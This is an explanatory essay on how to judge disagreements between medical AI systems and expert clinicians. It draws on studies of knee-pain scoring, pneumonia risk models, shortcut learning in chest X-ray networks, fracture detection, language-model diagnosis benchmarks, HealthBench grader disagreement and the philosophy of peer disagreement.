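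This result makes it less likely that the original finding was a quirk of one team's methods. But both teams studied the same group of volunteers, so the result does not show that the finding holds for other patients. Pierson and colleagues had called for tests in independent populations.

### Whether surgery would help

Pierson and colleagues also estimated how the network's score might change who could have a knee replacement. They counted a knee as potentially eligible if the patient had severe pain and the knee had a grade of at least 3. Under this rule, 11% of Black patients' knees were eligible, and the figure rose to 22% when the network's five categories replaced the grades, although the total number of knees rated severe stayed the same. They describe this analysis as speculative because they had no data on how surgeons make these decisions or on whether the newly eligible patients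 would benefit.

A separate study, *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues, 2026), used records from Emory, a US health system, to sort 20,030 patients into three groups by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. In one group, pain averaged about 8 out of 10 despite only moderate grades, and 54% of the patients were Black. In an older group with higher grades, pain averaged about 4, and 29% were Black. Yet the group in more pain had knee replacements at 0.73 times the rate of the older group, after adjustment for grade, pain, age, sex and race.

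These figures fit Pierson's concern that surgeons rely on the grade and pass over some patients in severe pain. But Alkhatatbeh and colleagues liken the high-pain group to people with heightened pain sensitivity, whose nervous systems amplify pain. They suggest early pain management for such patients instead of repeated treatments aimed at the joint. Their data cannot show which view is right, because the grades came from a network that imitates the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, so any damage the scale leaves out is missing from the records too.

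The results of past operations don't settle the question either. *Preoperatively predicting failure to achieve the minimum clinically important difference*, a study of knee replacements at one medical centre, found no racial difference in how often patients improved by a worthwhile amount. But those patients had all been selected for surgery in the usual way, which may exclude the people Pierson and colleagues had in mind. A direct test would recruit people with severe pain, a low grade and a high network score, randomly assign them to surgery or other care, and compare their pain afterwards.

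## Pneumonia and fractures: disagreements in which the network was wrong

The network trained on knee pain may have found damage that radiologists' grades leave out. But networks also learn patterns that experts are right to reject. In one well-known case, the pattern held for the patients in the records, but acting on it could have killed people.

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks reached an area under the curve of 0.86 on one set of records. Logistic regression, an older method that gives each fact about a patient a weight and adds the weights up, reached 0.77. The project's researchers still judged the networks too risky to use on patients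 and chose logistic regression.

Their reason came from a third method, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider these patients very high risk, so hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other people with pneumonia. Caruana (2017) notes that patients with asthma also tend to seek help sooner.

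The researchers could not read this rule from the neural networks' parameters, but they inferred that the networks had learned it from the same records. The inference is plausible because logistic regression had learned the rule too, though there they could correct it by changing a single weight. They also knew of ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthma patients, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network might recommend sending them home.

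### From a true pattern to a dangerous recommendation

To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people with asthma get pneumonia. Hospitals put 950 of them in intensive care, where 4% die, and treat the other 50 at home, where 25% die. About 50 people die in total, or 5%, compared with 11% of all patients in one of the project's real datasets. A network given the patients' histories and test results, but not their later treatment, would learn to predict a 5% risk of death for people with asthma.

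A hospital then uses the network to decide whom to admit. Because a 5% risk looks low, the hospital sends all 1,000 patients home. If they are as ill as the 50 patients who were already treated at home, about 250 of them die instead of 50.

Let *q* be the share of asthma patients who get intensive care, *r*₁ their risk of death with it and *r*₀ their risk at home. The death rate in the records is *qr*₁ + (1 − *q*)*r*₀, but the hospital needs to know *r*₀. When *q* is close to 1, the recorded rate is close to *r*₁. The few patients treated at home are little help in estimating *r*₀, because doctors probably chose them for being less ill. Caruana (2022) comments that the same kind of model is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments.

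Testing the network on other patients from the same records would not expose the danger, because the asthma patients among them had also received intensive care. About 5% of those asthma patients would have died, as the network predicted. Correcting the prediction to 25% would raise the network's average squared error on asthma patients in this example from 0.048 to 0.088, so the network would look worse. A doctor who called every asthma patient high-risk would appear to be wrong about 95% of them. There is little doubt about who died, so errors in the reference standard do not explain these results.

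The doctors could tell that the network was wrong because they knew what caused the pattern. Their explanation accounted for the low death rate and implied that the rate would rise if hospitals withdrew the treatment. When Caruana and colleagues later trained a more readable model on 9,847 of the project's patients, it learned the asthma pattern again. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they recommend investigating them before removing them from the model.

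### Recognising the hospital instead of the disease

An X-ray network can score well by recognising where an image was taken. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center. Its area under the curve was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885) on X-rays from Indiana.

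Even the first figure was misleading, because the network scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. Pooling them raised the score because 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, scores 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each. Technicians place a metal token in the picture to mark left or right, and its style varies between hospitals, but the network could also identify the hospital from most other parts of the image. Another network correctly classified all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai as coming from a ward or the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers,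 and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The researchers noticed the differences between the images only when they looked through them by hand.

To test whether networks exploit such differences, they trained several on sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but they varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
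|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When pneumonia was equally common at the training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. As the difference in pneumonia rates grew, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana. Putting most of the cases at NIH instead also produced a high score at the training hospitals and a lower one in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the experiment isolates the effect of that difference, which a simple comparison of hospitals cannot do.

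Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, some developers trained networks on data in which all the infected patients' X-rays came from one source and all the others from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this approach by combining 408 X-rays of infected patients, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 older X-rays from NIH.

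The network's area under the curve was 0.992 on new images from these sources and 0.76 on X-rays from Spain. Guessing scores 0.5, so the network lost about half of its advantage over guessing. A network trained on the Spanish X-rays fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first collection, even though the infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data came from the same region.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cause by mapping the parts of each image that most affected the network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, image edges and shoulders. The researchers edited some of these features and ran the network again. In one example, they gave an uninfected patient's X-ray the marker from an infected patient's, and the network's estimated chance of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about even. Hardly any of 1,000 swaps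 of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving another patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image multiplied the estimated odds by more than 600, though neither change gives a doctor any reason to revise the diagnosis.

The researchers also tested other explanations for the drop in Spain. Simpler networks did no better there, and counting only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 did not close the gap. Such networks probably harmed few patients, if any. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) quotes DeGrave as saying that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", because doctors usually relied on laboratory tests.

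### Public X-ray collections in 2025

Networks trained on public X-ray collections still have these problems. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four large collections and tested them on the other three. The table gives the area under the curve for one of the strongest designs, averaged over six labels, including pneumonia and "no finding".

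| Training collection | Same collection | Other three collections |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.848 | 0.550–0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.879 | 0.478–0.501 |
| ChestX-ray14 (NIH) | 0.921 | 0.516–0.723 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.944 | 0.578–0.814 |

The network trained in Boston did no better than guessing on any of the other collections. But the individual figures are not very stable. Another design trained in Boston scored 0.860 on the Spanish X-rays, compared with 0.490 for this one. No design was reliably better than the rest across collections.

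Cut-offs chosen on one collection of images also failed on others. One network trained on the NIH images had a sensitivity of 99.9% and a specificity of 0.1% on the Boston images, so it classified nearly every image as positive. A radiologist would often disagree with it and would usually be right.

As in 2018, a network could identify the source of almost every X-ray. Rafferty and Rajan infer that networks may use differences between sources in place of signs of disease, but their tests do not distinguish this from the effect of labelling errors. Software had extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and sometimes recorded pneumonia when the report had ruled it out. Two radiologists each reviewed 120 X-rays from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, and agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels in either set. For pneumonia, they agreed with between 15% and 45%. At least one of them disputed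 the labels of 70 CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64. The sample contained equal numbers of each label, so it does not give the error rate for a whole collection. But a network that learned one collection's labelling mistakes would lose accuracy on another even if it made no use of markers or scanner differences.

A network can also fail on some groups of patients within a single collection. On the Stanford X-rays, the design in the table scored 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 but only 0.597 for those under 40. Rafferty and Rajan link such gaps to the number of patients of each age in the training data. That cannot be the whole explanation, because people over 65 made up 63% of the Spanish collection and the network still did worse on them than on those aged 40 to 64 (0.824 against 0.966). A radiologist who disagrees with the Stanford network about a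 30-year-old therefore has a stronger case than one would expect from the network's average score.

The choice of data matters a good deal. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients' images in COVIDx, a collection assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) reports that adding more images does not necessarily solve such problems, and offers software for finding them before training. Some networks do perform well at other hospitals, as the Mayo Clinic's network for detecting weak hearts from ECGs did at four other US health systems.

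### Fractures in children with brittle bones

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested commercial fracture-detection software on 48 young patients with osteogenesis imperfecta, an inherited condition that makes bones break easily and affects about one person in 10,000. The software had done well on ordinary patients, with a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 84.6% in an earlier study of 478 children. On examinations of the patients with osteogenesis imperfecta, its sensitivity fell to 86.2% and its specificity to 57.1%.

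Two consultant radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience with children, set the reference standard by agreeing on the location of every fracture. They knew why each X-ray had been ordered and could consult any earlier ones. The software and the seven radiologists it was compared with had neither kind of information. Earlier images are especially useful here because repeated breaks change the shape of a bone and can make an old injury hard to tell from a new one. The consultants were still human readers, though, and could have made the same mistakes as the other radiologists.

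At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 cases, and they were right in 76 of them (88%). The software had missed a fracture in 52 of those 76 cases and had marked one that was not there in the other 24. The software was right in the remaining ten cases, seven of which were false alarms by the radiologists.

The patients' condition probably explains many of the misses. Of their 206 fractures, 166 were already healing, and some of the bones contained metal rods. The developers had trained the software on more than 600,000 X-rays, but not specifically on fragile bones, and only about 8% of the training images came from children aged 12 or under. The study had no comparison group with healthy bones, so it cannot show how much of the drop was due to the condition. The researchers also counted healing fractures while a break was still visible, which may have added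 to the misses if the software had learned mainly from fresh ones.

Prevalence alone can change which side makes more errors, but in these patients the software's sensitivity and specificity were also lower than in ordinary children, so a doctor who relied on the earlier figures would have trusted it too much. The radiologists' specialist experience, however, was relevant to these patients.

The 88% figure also depends on comparing the software with a large majority. Judged on whether each image showed any fracture, the software was wrong on 60 of 336 images and the average radiologist on about 52. When it disagreed with a single radiologist, the software could therefore have been wrong as little as 54% of the time.

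The software also helped the radiologists. When they reread the images with its marks at least eight weeks later, their average accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% to 90.7%, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms, though they missed slightly more individual fractures. They had all read the images without help first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

### When an expert's objection is evidence

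Without these further checks, it would have been unclear whether the network had made a mistake or noticed something the experts had missed. In a similar dispute, the network can be right. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* (2022) describes 38 X-rays that a radiologist had marked as normal, from patients whose COVID-19 was confirmed by laboratory tests. A network flagged 17 of them. The radiologist may have read some of these correctly, since an infected person's lungs can look normal, and the count does not show what the network was responding to. But a doctor who dismissed every COVID-19 network because of the earlier failures would have ignored 17 correct warnings.

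Experts may object to a surprising answer whether or not it is right, so their surprise is weak evidence that it is wrong. An objection is stronger when someone can check its consequences. If a network relies on a marker, changing the marker should change its answer. If intensive care explains why asthma patients survive, asthma patients who don't receive it should do worse. If software is poor at recognising fractures in fragile bones, it should make more errors in children with fragile bones.

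Each kind of check has limits. A drop in performance at another hospital may come from different labels, and editing an image tests only the features someone thought to edit. Subgroups may contain too few patients for a clear result. A plausible cause can also be wrong, which is why Caruana and colleagues wanted to investigate the chest pain pattern before removing it.

Good results at another hospital do not rule out a bad pattern either. The asthma pattern would probably hold wherever hospitals give these patients intensive care. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals. If infection is more common in one sex at both places, a network could use the patient's sex to improve its score without detecting the disease in the lungs.

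Zech and colleagues discuss a similar problem with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by putting a tube in the chest. Many X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead. It could do well at any hospital where such X-rays are common but miss newly arrived emergency patients who have no tube yet. A radiologist who pointed this out would have good reason to doubt the network when it found no collapsed lung, even if the network had passed tests at ten other hospitals.

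## Written cases: judging language models by known diagnoses and by other doctors

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, then trained further to give useful answers. Given a written description of a patient, it produces a diagnosis the same way, one word at a time.

When a language model and a doctor disagree about a patient, researchers can compare both answers with the patient's diagnosis if later tests established it. Otherwise, they can ask other doctors to judge the answers. A known diagnosis is the more reliable standard, but requiring one limits a study to patients whose illness was eventually identified.

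### Hard cases with a published answer

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system that uses a language model to work through a case step by step. A Korean news report, Park (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the main results. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

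As in the earlier examples, the two error rates limit how often each side can have been at fault when they disagreed. If both percentages apply to the same hard cases, the system was right in at least 79% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right. For the emergency cases, the minimum is 73%.

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) began each case with a summary of two or three sentences. One summary described a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding around a tonsil, whose symptoms had not improved with antimicrobial drugs. The physician or the system could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis.

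A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", held the full case file and released a finding only when someone asked for it. If someone ordered a test that the file did not mention, the gatekeeper made up a plausible result, because replying "not available" would have hinted that the test was irrelevant. The file included the diagnosis, so an invented result could have revealed it. Physicians checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for this problem, flagged eight, and decided after discussion that none had revealed the diagnosis.

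MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, another looks for evidence against the favourite, and a third objects to expensive tests that would add little. In the 2025 version, the panel lowered costs substantially but raised accuracy only slightly. OpenAI's model o3, working alone, scored 78.6% and ordered tests worth $7,850 per case. MAI-DxO with the same model scored 79.9% for about $2,400, less than the physicians' $2,963. Its best score, 85.5%, came from running several panels at once and cost $7,184 per case.

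### How the answers were marked

Doctors often describe the same illness in different words, so simply matching an answer's wording to the published diagnosis would not work. Nori and colleagues had a language model score each answer from 1 to 5, using criteria that physicians had written. An answer counted as right if it scored at least 4, which meant that any missing detail would not have changed the patient's care much.

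Microsoft's own physicians checked the automatic marks by grading 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the participants'. They disagreed with five of the 112 marks, and thought four of those five were too strict. The marks came from o3, the same model that produced the system's answers, so the marks and the answers might share some mistakes. But o3 compared each answer with the published diagnosis, and errors on about 4% of answers could not create a gap of 47 points.

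The pass mark was hard on generalists, though. An answer that was in the right general category but seriously wrong about the cause or site of the disease scored 3, which was a fail. A family doctor who suspects cancer but cannot name the type, and refers the patient to a specialist, has done the job well, but could easily have failed this test.

### What the physicians had to work with

The 21 physicians in the 2025 version practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and diagnosed 19.9% correctly. The best of them got 41% right. They could not use search engines, because the original cases are online. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* objected that they also could not consult colleagues, textbooks or AI.

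The published study partly addresses this objection. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system was more than twice as accurate as physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. These resources account for 14 of the 61 percentage points between the system's 83% and the unaided physicians' 22%. Finding the original case online would have raised the physicians' score, so it could not explain the system's lead.

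Critics have also objected to the choice of physicians. Park cites the technology site TechCrunch's point that specialists or teams would normally handle cases this difficult, and Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) makes a similar point. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the fair comparison is with a single physician or a whole hospital team. On these figures, a generalist who disagrees with MAI-DxO about a rare blood disease is probably wrong, but the figures are little evidence about whether a blood specialist who disagrees with it is wrong.

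### Whether the system could have remembered the answers

The journal's articles are behind a paywall, but some may still be in the text that language models learn from, diagnoses included. A model that had memorised a case would score well on it without working out the diagnosis.

Nori and colleagues withheld the 56 most recent cases, published in 2024 and 2025, from the system's developers until the design was final. Most of these cases appeared after the models' training data ended. The system did about as well on them as on the 248 older cases, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of its score in 2025. A newer model needs to be checked again, because its training data may extend past those dates.

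### What published cases leave out

Medical students learn to consider common diseases before rare ones, because a common disease is a likelier explanation for a patient's symptoms. The Stack asked whether MAI-DxO had learned to diagnose rare diseases without learning to recognise common ones. Journals choose difficult and instructive cases, so how often a disease appears in them differs from how often doctors see it in practice.

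A program's lead over doctors on published cases may shrink or even reverse in a clinic. Suppose a set of symptoms comes from a common disease in 99 patients out of 100 and from a rare one in the other. Few journals would print the common cases, so the rare disease might account for nine in ten of those published. A program that always named the rare disease would then beat a doctor who always named the common one by 90% to 10% on published cases, but lose by 1% to 99% on ordinary patients. MAI-DxO is far less crude than this program, since it orders tests before it answers, and the journal's cases do include common illnesses such as pneumonia from COVID-19.

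The test also included no patients who were healthy or had harmless complaints, so, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, it could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected serious disease in every tired patient would not be penalized on this test, but in a family practice it would send many people for scans they did not need.

The emergency cases partly ease the worry about rare diseases. The system's lead fell from 47 points to 33, mostly because the physicians did better, but it was still large. These patients were ill enough to go into hospital, so the result is probably weak evidence about false alarms in people with little wrong with them. The correct answers presumably came from hospital records, so the system would have been judged against the conclusions of the doctors who treated the patients, which are less certain than a diagnosis published in a journal with the evidence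 for it.

Requiring a known diagnosis also excludes patients whose illness nobody ever identified. For them, the best response may be to treat the symptoms, wait, or admit that the cause is unclear. A test that accepts only one final diagnosis gives no credit for any of these responses.

A model can also reach the right diagnosis but do poorly at earlier steps. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a study led from Harvard Medical School in which language models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors need such a list at the start of a visit to decide which dangerous possibilities to rule out first. MAI-DxO had to choose its own questions and tests, so its score reflects some of this skill, but a patient could still be harmed before it reached the right answer.

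None of the answers affected a real patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, raised a similar objection to the publicity for a different paper in *Science*. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, he pointed out that the models had given second opinions and had not made decisions or managed patients in real time. Microsoft's next test will be closer to real-time care. Reuters reports that Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will assess how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms, which means deciding who needs care most urgently before anyone knows the final diagnosis.

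### Urgent care visits without a known answer

Many ordinary visits never produce a firm diagnosis. A patient with a cough gets advice, recovers, and never has the test that would have identified the cause. Other doctors can still judge whether the advice was good.

Dan Zeltzer, an economist at Tel Aviv University, and colleagues used this approach in 2025 to study a virtual urgent care service run by Cedars-Sinai, a medical centre in Los Angeles. Before each visit, the patient answers questions in a written chat with an AI system from the company K Health. The system uses the answers and the patient's medical record to suggest a diagnosis and treatment to the physician, who talks to the patient and decides what to do.

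The researchers compared the system's first advice with the physician's final decision in 461 visits from June and July 2024 by adults with respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. The two matched in 262 visits (57%) and differed in 199. Physician judges then rated each as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful. They did this for all 199 visits where the two differed and for a sample of the matching visits, which the researchers weighted to represent all 262.

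The judges rated the system's advice optimal in 77.1% of all 461 visits and the physician's decision optimal in 67.1%. They considered 2.8% of the system's advice and 4.6% of the physicians' decisions potentially harmful. They rated the system higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equally in 67.9%.

These percentages include the visits on which the system and the physician agreed. If nearly all the unequal ratings came from the 199 disagreements, which seems likely, the judges preferred the system in about 96 of them, preferred the physician in about 52, and rated the other 51 equally. So when a physician disagreed with the system, the physician's decision was better roughly a quarter of the time and just as good another quarter of the time.

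The system did better at following treatment guidelines and spotting warning signs. In Zeltzer's examples, it was less likely to suggest antibiotics for a viral infection, and it gave more weight to eye pain in a contact lens wearer, which can signal a serious infection. The physicians were better at adjusting to what they learned during the visit. A patient with COVID-19 might report shortness of breath in the chat, and the system would recommend the emergency department, while the physician could see that the patient was only congested.

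In a case like that, the system's advice was wrong for the patient but may have been sensible given the answers it had received. The comparison is uneven because the physician had the conversation as well as the chat. That makes the system's lead more impressive if the judges assessed how well each decision suited the patient.

### How far to trust the ratings

Unlike the cardiologists in the blinded ultrasound trial, the judges knew which advice came from the system, so their opinions of AI could have shifted the ratings in either direction. If bias had led them to wrongly prefer the system in 22 of the 148 visits with unequal ratings, or about one in seven, an unbiased count would have been tied at 74 each. That much bias is not implausible when the choice is often between two acceptable treatments.

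K Health also paid for the study. This does not show that the ratings were flawed, but it is a reason for people with no stake in the product to repeat the study, using judges who cannot tell whether the advice came from a computer or a physician. Removing the labels might not be enough, because a computer's list of recommendations looks different from a physician's notes. Someone would have to rewrite both in the same style.

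It is also unknown whether the physicians looked at the system's advice before deciding. If they did, some of the 262 matches may be cases where the physician just accepted the advice, which would have improved the physicians' own ratings when it was good and could have led them into the system's mistakes when it was bad. In the 199 disagreements, the physicians would have considered the advice and rejected it, so the ratings would be evidence against their judgement in overruling the system. If they never looked, the study compares two independent opinions and does not show what physicians do with such advice.

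The design avoids one weakness of the lung clot study, which re-examined only the disputed scans. Here the judges also rated some of the visits on which the system and the physician agreed, so they could catch errors that both had made. However, the results cover only visits for which the system's confidence was high enough for it to give advice, and only a few groups of symptoms at one medical centre.

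Each rating is still one physician's opinion of work by another physician or a computer. A second judge might have disagreed, and a much larger collection of ratings gives some idea of how often that happens.

### How often physicians disagree about a model's answer

HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, tests language models on written conversations about health. A model's response has to meet criteria such as asking for missing information or telling the user to seek emergency care. To check the grading, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these decisions, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of one conversation, one response and one criterion.

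The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. This has a surprisingly large effect on negative marks, because 77% of all marks were positive. Suppose that two physicians mark each of 1,000 cases, as they did for 94% of the real ones. At these rates, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Marks from the two physicians | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both say the response meets the criterion | 658 |
| One says it does, the other says it does not | 225 |
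| Both say it does not | 117 |

The 225 splits contain 225 negative marks, and the 117 agreed failures contain 234. So when one physician marks a response down, there is about a 49% chance that the other would pass it. When one physician passes a response, the chance that the other would mark it down is only about 15%.

A low mark from one physician is therefore that physician's opinion, and a second would agree only about half the time. When the two disagree, there is no majority or test result to settle who is right, and the model may have made a real mistake that only one of them noticed.

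### How much of the disagreement can be explained

Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outliers among the physicians, but removing their votes lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few unusually harsh physicians did not cause most of the splits. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and the criterion accounted for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the case, on how the individual physician reacted to it, or on chance.

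The criterion explained even less of the variation in whether physicians disagreed, between 3.6% and 6.9%. Medical specialty did not explain much either, as none of 300 comparisons between pairs of specialties showed a reliable difference in how often physicians disagreed.

Missing information made a clearer difference to how often graders disagreed. Separate groups of physicians had already labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something the answer depended on. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the information was adequate but medicine had no settled answer, almost the same as the 13.2% for conversations with neither problem.

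Missing information could divide graders by leaving them to imagine different patients. If someone asks only whether ibuprofen is safe, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a patient with kidney disease. The same response is fine for the first and dangerous for the second. The result for unsettled questions is more surprising, but perhaps physicians who do not know the answer can still agree that a good response should admit the doubt. The criteria about expressing uncertainty did have the lowest rate of disagreement of the seven groups in HealthBench, at 19.2%.

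Even so, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried to predict which cases physicians would disagree on from features such as response length and the criterion's wording. Their best model had an area under the curve of 0.58, not far above guessing. They contrast this with the score of 0.78 in an earlier study that predicted disagreement between experts over eye photographs. Blurred or borderline photographs may be easier to recognise than conversations that will divide physicians.

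Some of the disagreements in HealthBench may come from physicians who would have judged the same case differently a second time. No physician marked the same case twice, so we can't tell from the data how many. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast tissue with borderline abnormalities repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### What a mark against the model is worth

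HealthBench's averages are more reliable than its individual marks. Graders differ little in overall strictness, so their scattered disagreements largely cancel out over thousands of cases. If one model scores clearly higher than another, physicians probably do prefer its responses. At Cedars-Sinai, the judgements favoured the system almost two to one. Scattered differences between judges would not by themselves have produced that result, but a preference shared by most judges could have.

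Disagreement among physicians also limits how closely a program that replaces human graders can match them. HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 for most of its grading. When two physicians disagree, the program can match only one of them, so even an ideal grader could match at most about 89% of the physicians' marks. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore attribute part of GPT-4.1's measured error to disagreement among the physicians. In OpenAI's check, the program matched physicians' marks about as often as physicians matched one another's.

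Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, goes further and argues that a high score shows agreement with a particular professional consensus, not with a fact about the patient. His example is counting plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Two experts can classify a borderline cell differently without either being simply wrong, and a majority vote then hides that the cell was borderline.

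This seems right for some of HealthBench's criteria, such as whether an answer was detailed enough, but not for every dispute about a patient. Someone either has a dangerous infection or does not, even if no test was done. Disagreements over incomplete conversations can often be remedied by stating the patient's age, illnesses and medicines before anyone marks the response. If two physicians still disagree, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest collecting more marks per case and reporting the contested cases separately, as Elangovan and colleagues did with chest X-rays.

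## A disputed treatment: what a doctor should believe and do

In most of the cases so far, the network and the expert disagreed about a fact, such as whether a scan showed a clot. They can also agree that there is a clot but disagree about how to treat it. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma describe an invented case of this kind in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026).

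A 75-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a racing heart. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the digestive tract. A CT scan shows a small clot in a minor lung artery. A network that recommends treatments advises a full dose of anticoagulants, drugs that keep clots from growing and new ones from forming. Hospitals have used this network for more than five years, and it performs about as well as doctors. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would give no drugs and watch the patient closely.

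Up to 30% of people with an untreated lung clot die, but that figure is for lung clots in general. Anticoagulants can cause major bleeding, and small clots in minor arteries may not always need treatment, especially in people at high risk of bleeding. Because the evidence is mixed, clinical guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

Some invented numbers show how both sides could be partly right. Suppose that of 100 patients like this one, 3 would have another serious clot without the drugs and 1 with them, while 2 would have a serious bleed without the drugs and 5 with them. Treating all 100 would prevent two clots and cause three bleeds, so it is the better choice only if a clot is more than one and a half times as bad as a bleed. The network's recommendation and Dr Parker's could both be based on these four numbers and still differ in how they weigh a clot against a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues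 point out that both recommendations are cautious, since one guards against a clot and the other against a bleed.

### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers usually start with a simpler problem, in which two people reach opposite conclusions about a factual question even though they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Such people are called "epistemic peers". Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that each should think the other just as likely to be right.

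In his example, you and a friend who judges horse races as well as you do watch a race. You are sure that horse A won, and your friend is equally sure that horse B won. Suppose you could reasonably be 70% confident that you were right. After 100 such disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70, and would conclude that you were the better judge without learning the result of any race. Elga considers this absurd. It would be like a hospital deciding that its radiologists were more accurate than its network just by counting how often they disagreed.

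Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives a medical example. Two doctors have studied the same patient and the same research. One thinks theory A is 65% likely to explain the symptoms and theory B 35%, while the other has the figures reversed. Each theory calls for a different treatment, and the treatment for A is excruciatingly painful. Christensen argues that the first doctor cannot admit that the colleague's view has just as much support and still prescribe the painful treatment because of that 65%. The doctor has to find fault with the colleague's reasoning or become less confident. If both doctors move to 50%, and each treatment works equally well when its theory is true, they no longer have a reason to cause the extra pain.

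In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly objects that splitting the difference gives too much weight to opinions and too little to the evidence behind them. Suppose the test results strongly support one diagnosis, and one doctor reads them correctly while an equally able colleague misreads them. If both split the difference, the results no longer affect what they believe. On Kelly's "total evidence view", each doctor's opinion is evidence to be weighed along with the test results. The doctor who read the results correctly should become less confident, but need not drop to 50%.

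Opinions can still outweigh the other evidence if enough capable people reach them independently. Kelly adds that an opinion counts for less when people share it because they had the same teacher. Two doctors who trained together may make the same mistakes, so they can wrongly outvote a more accurate network.

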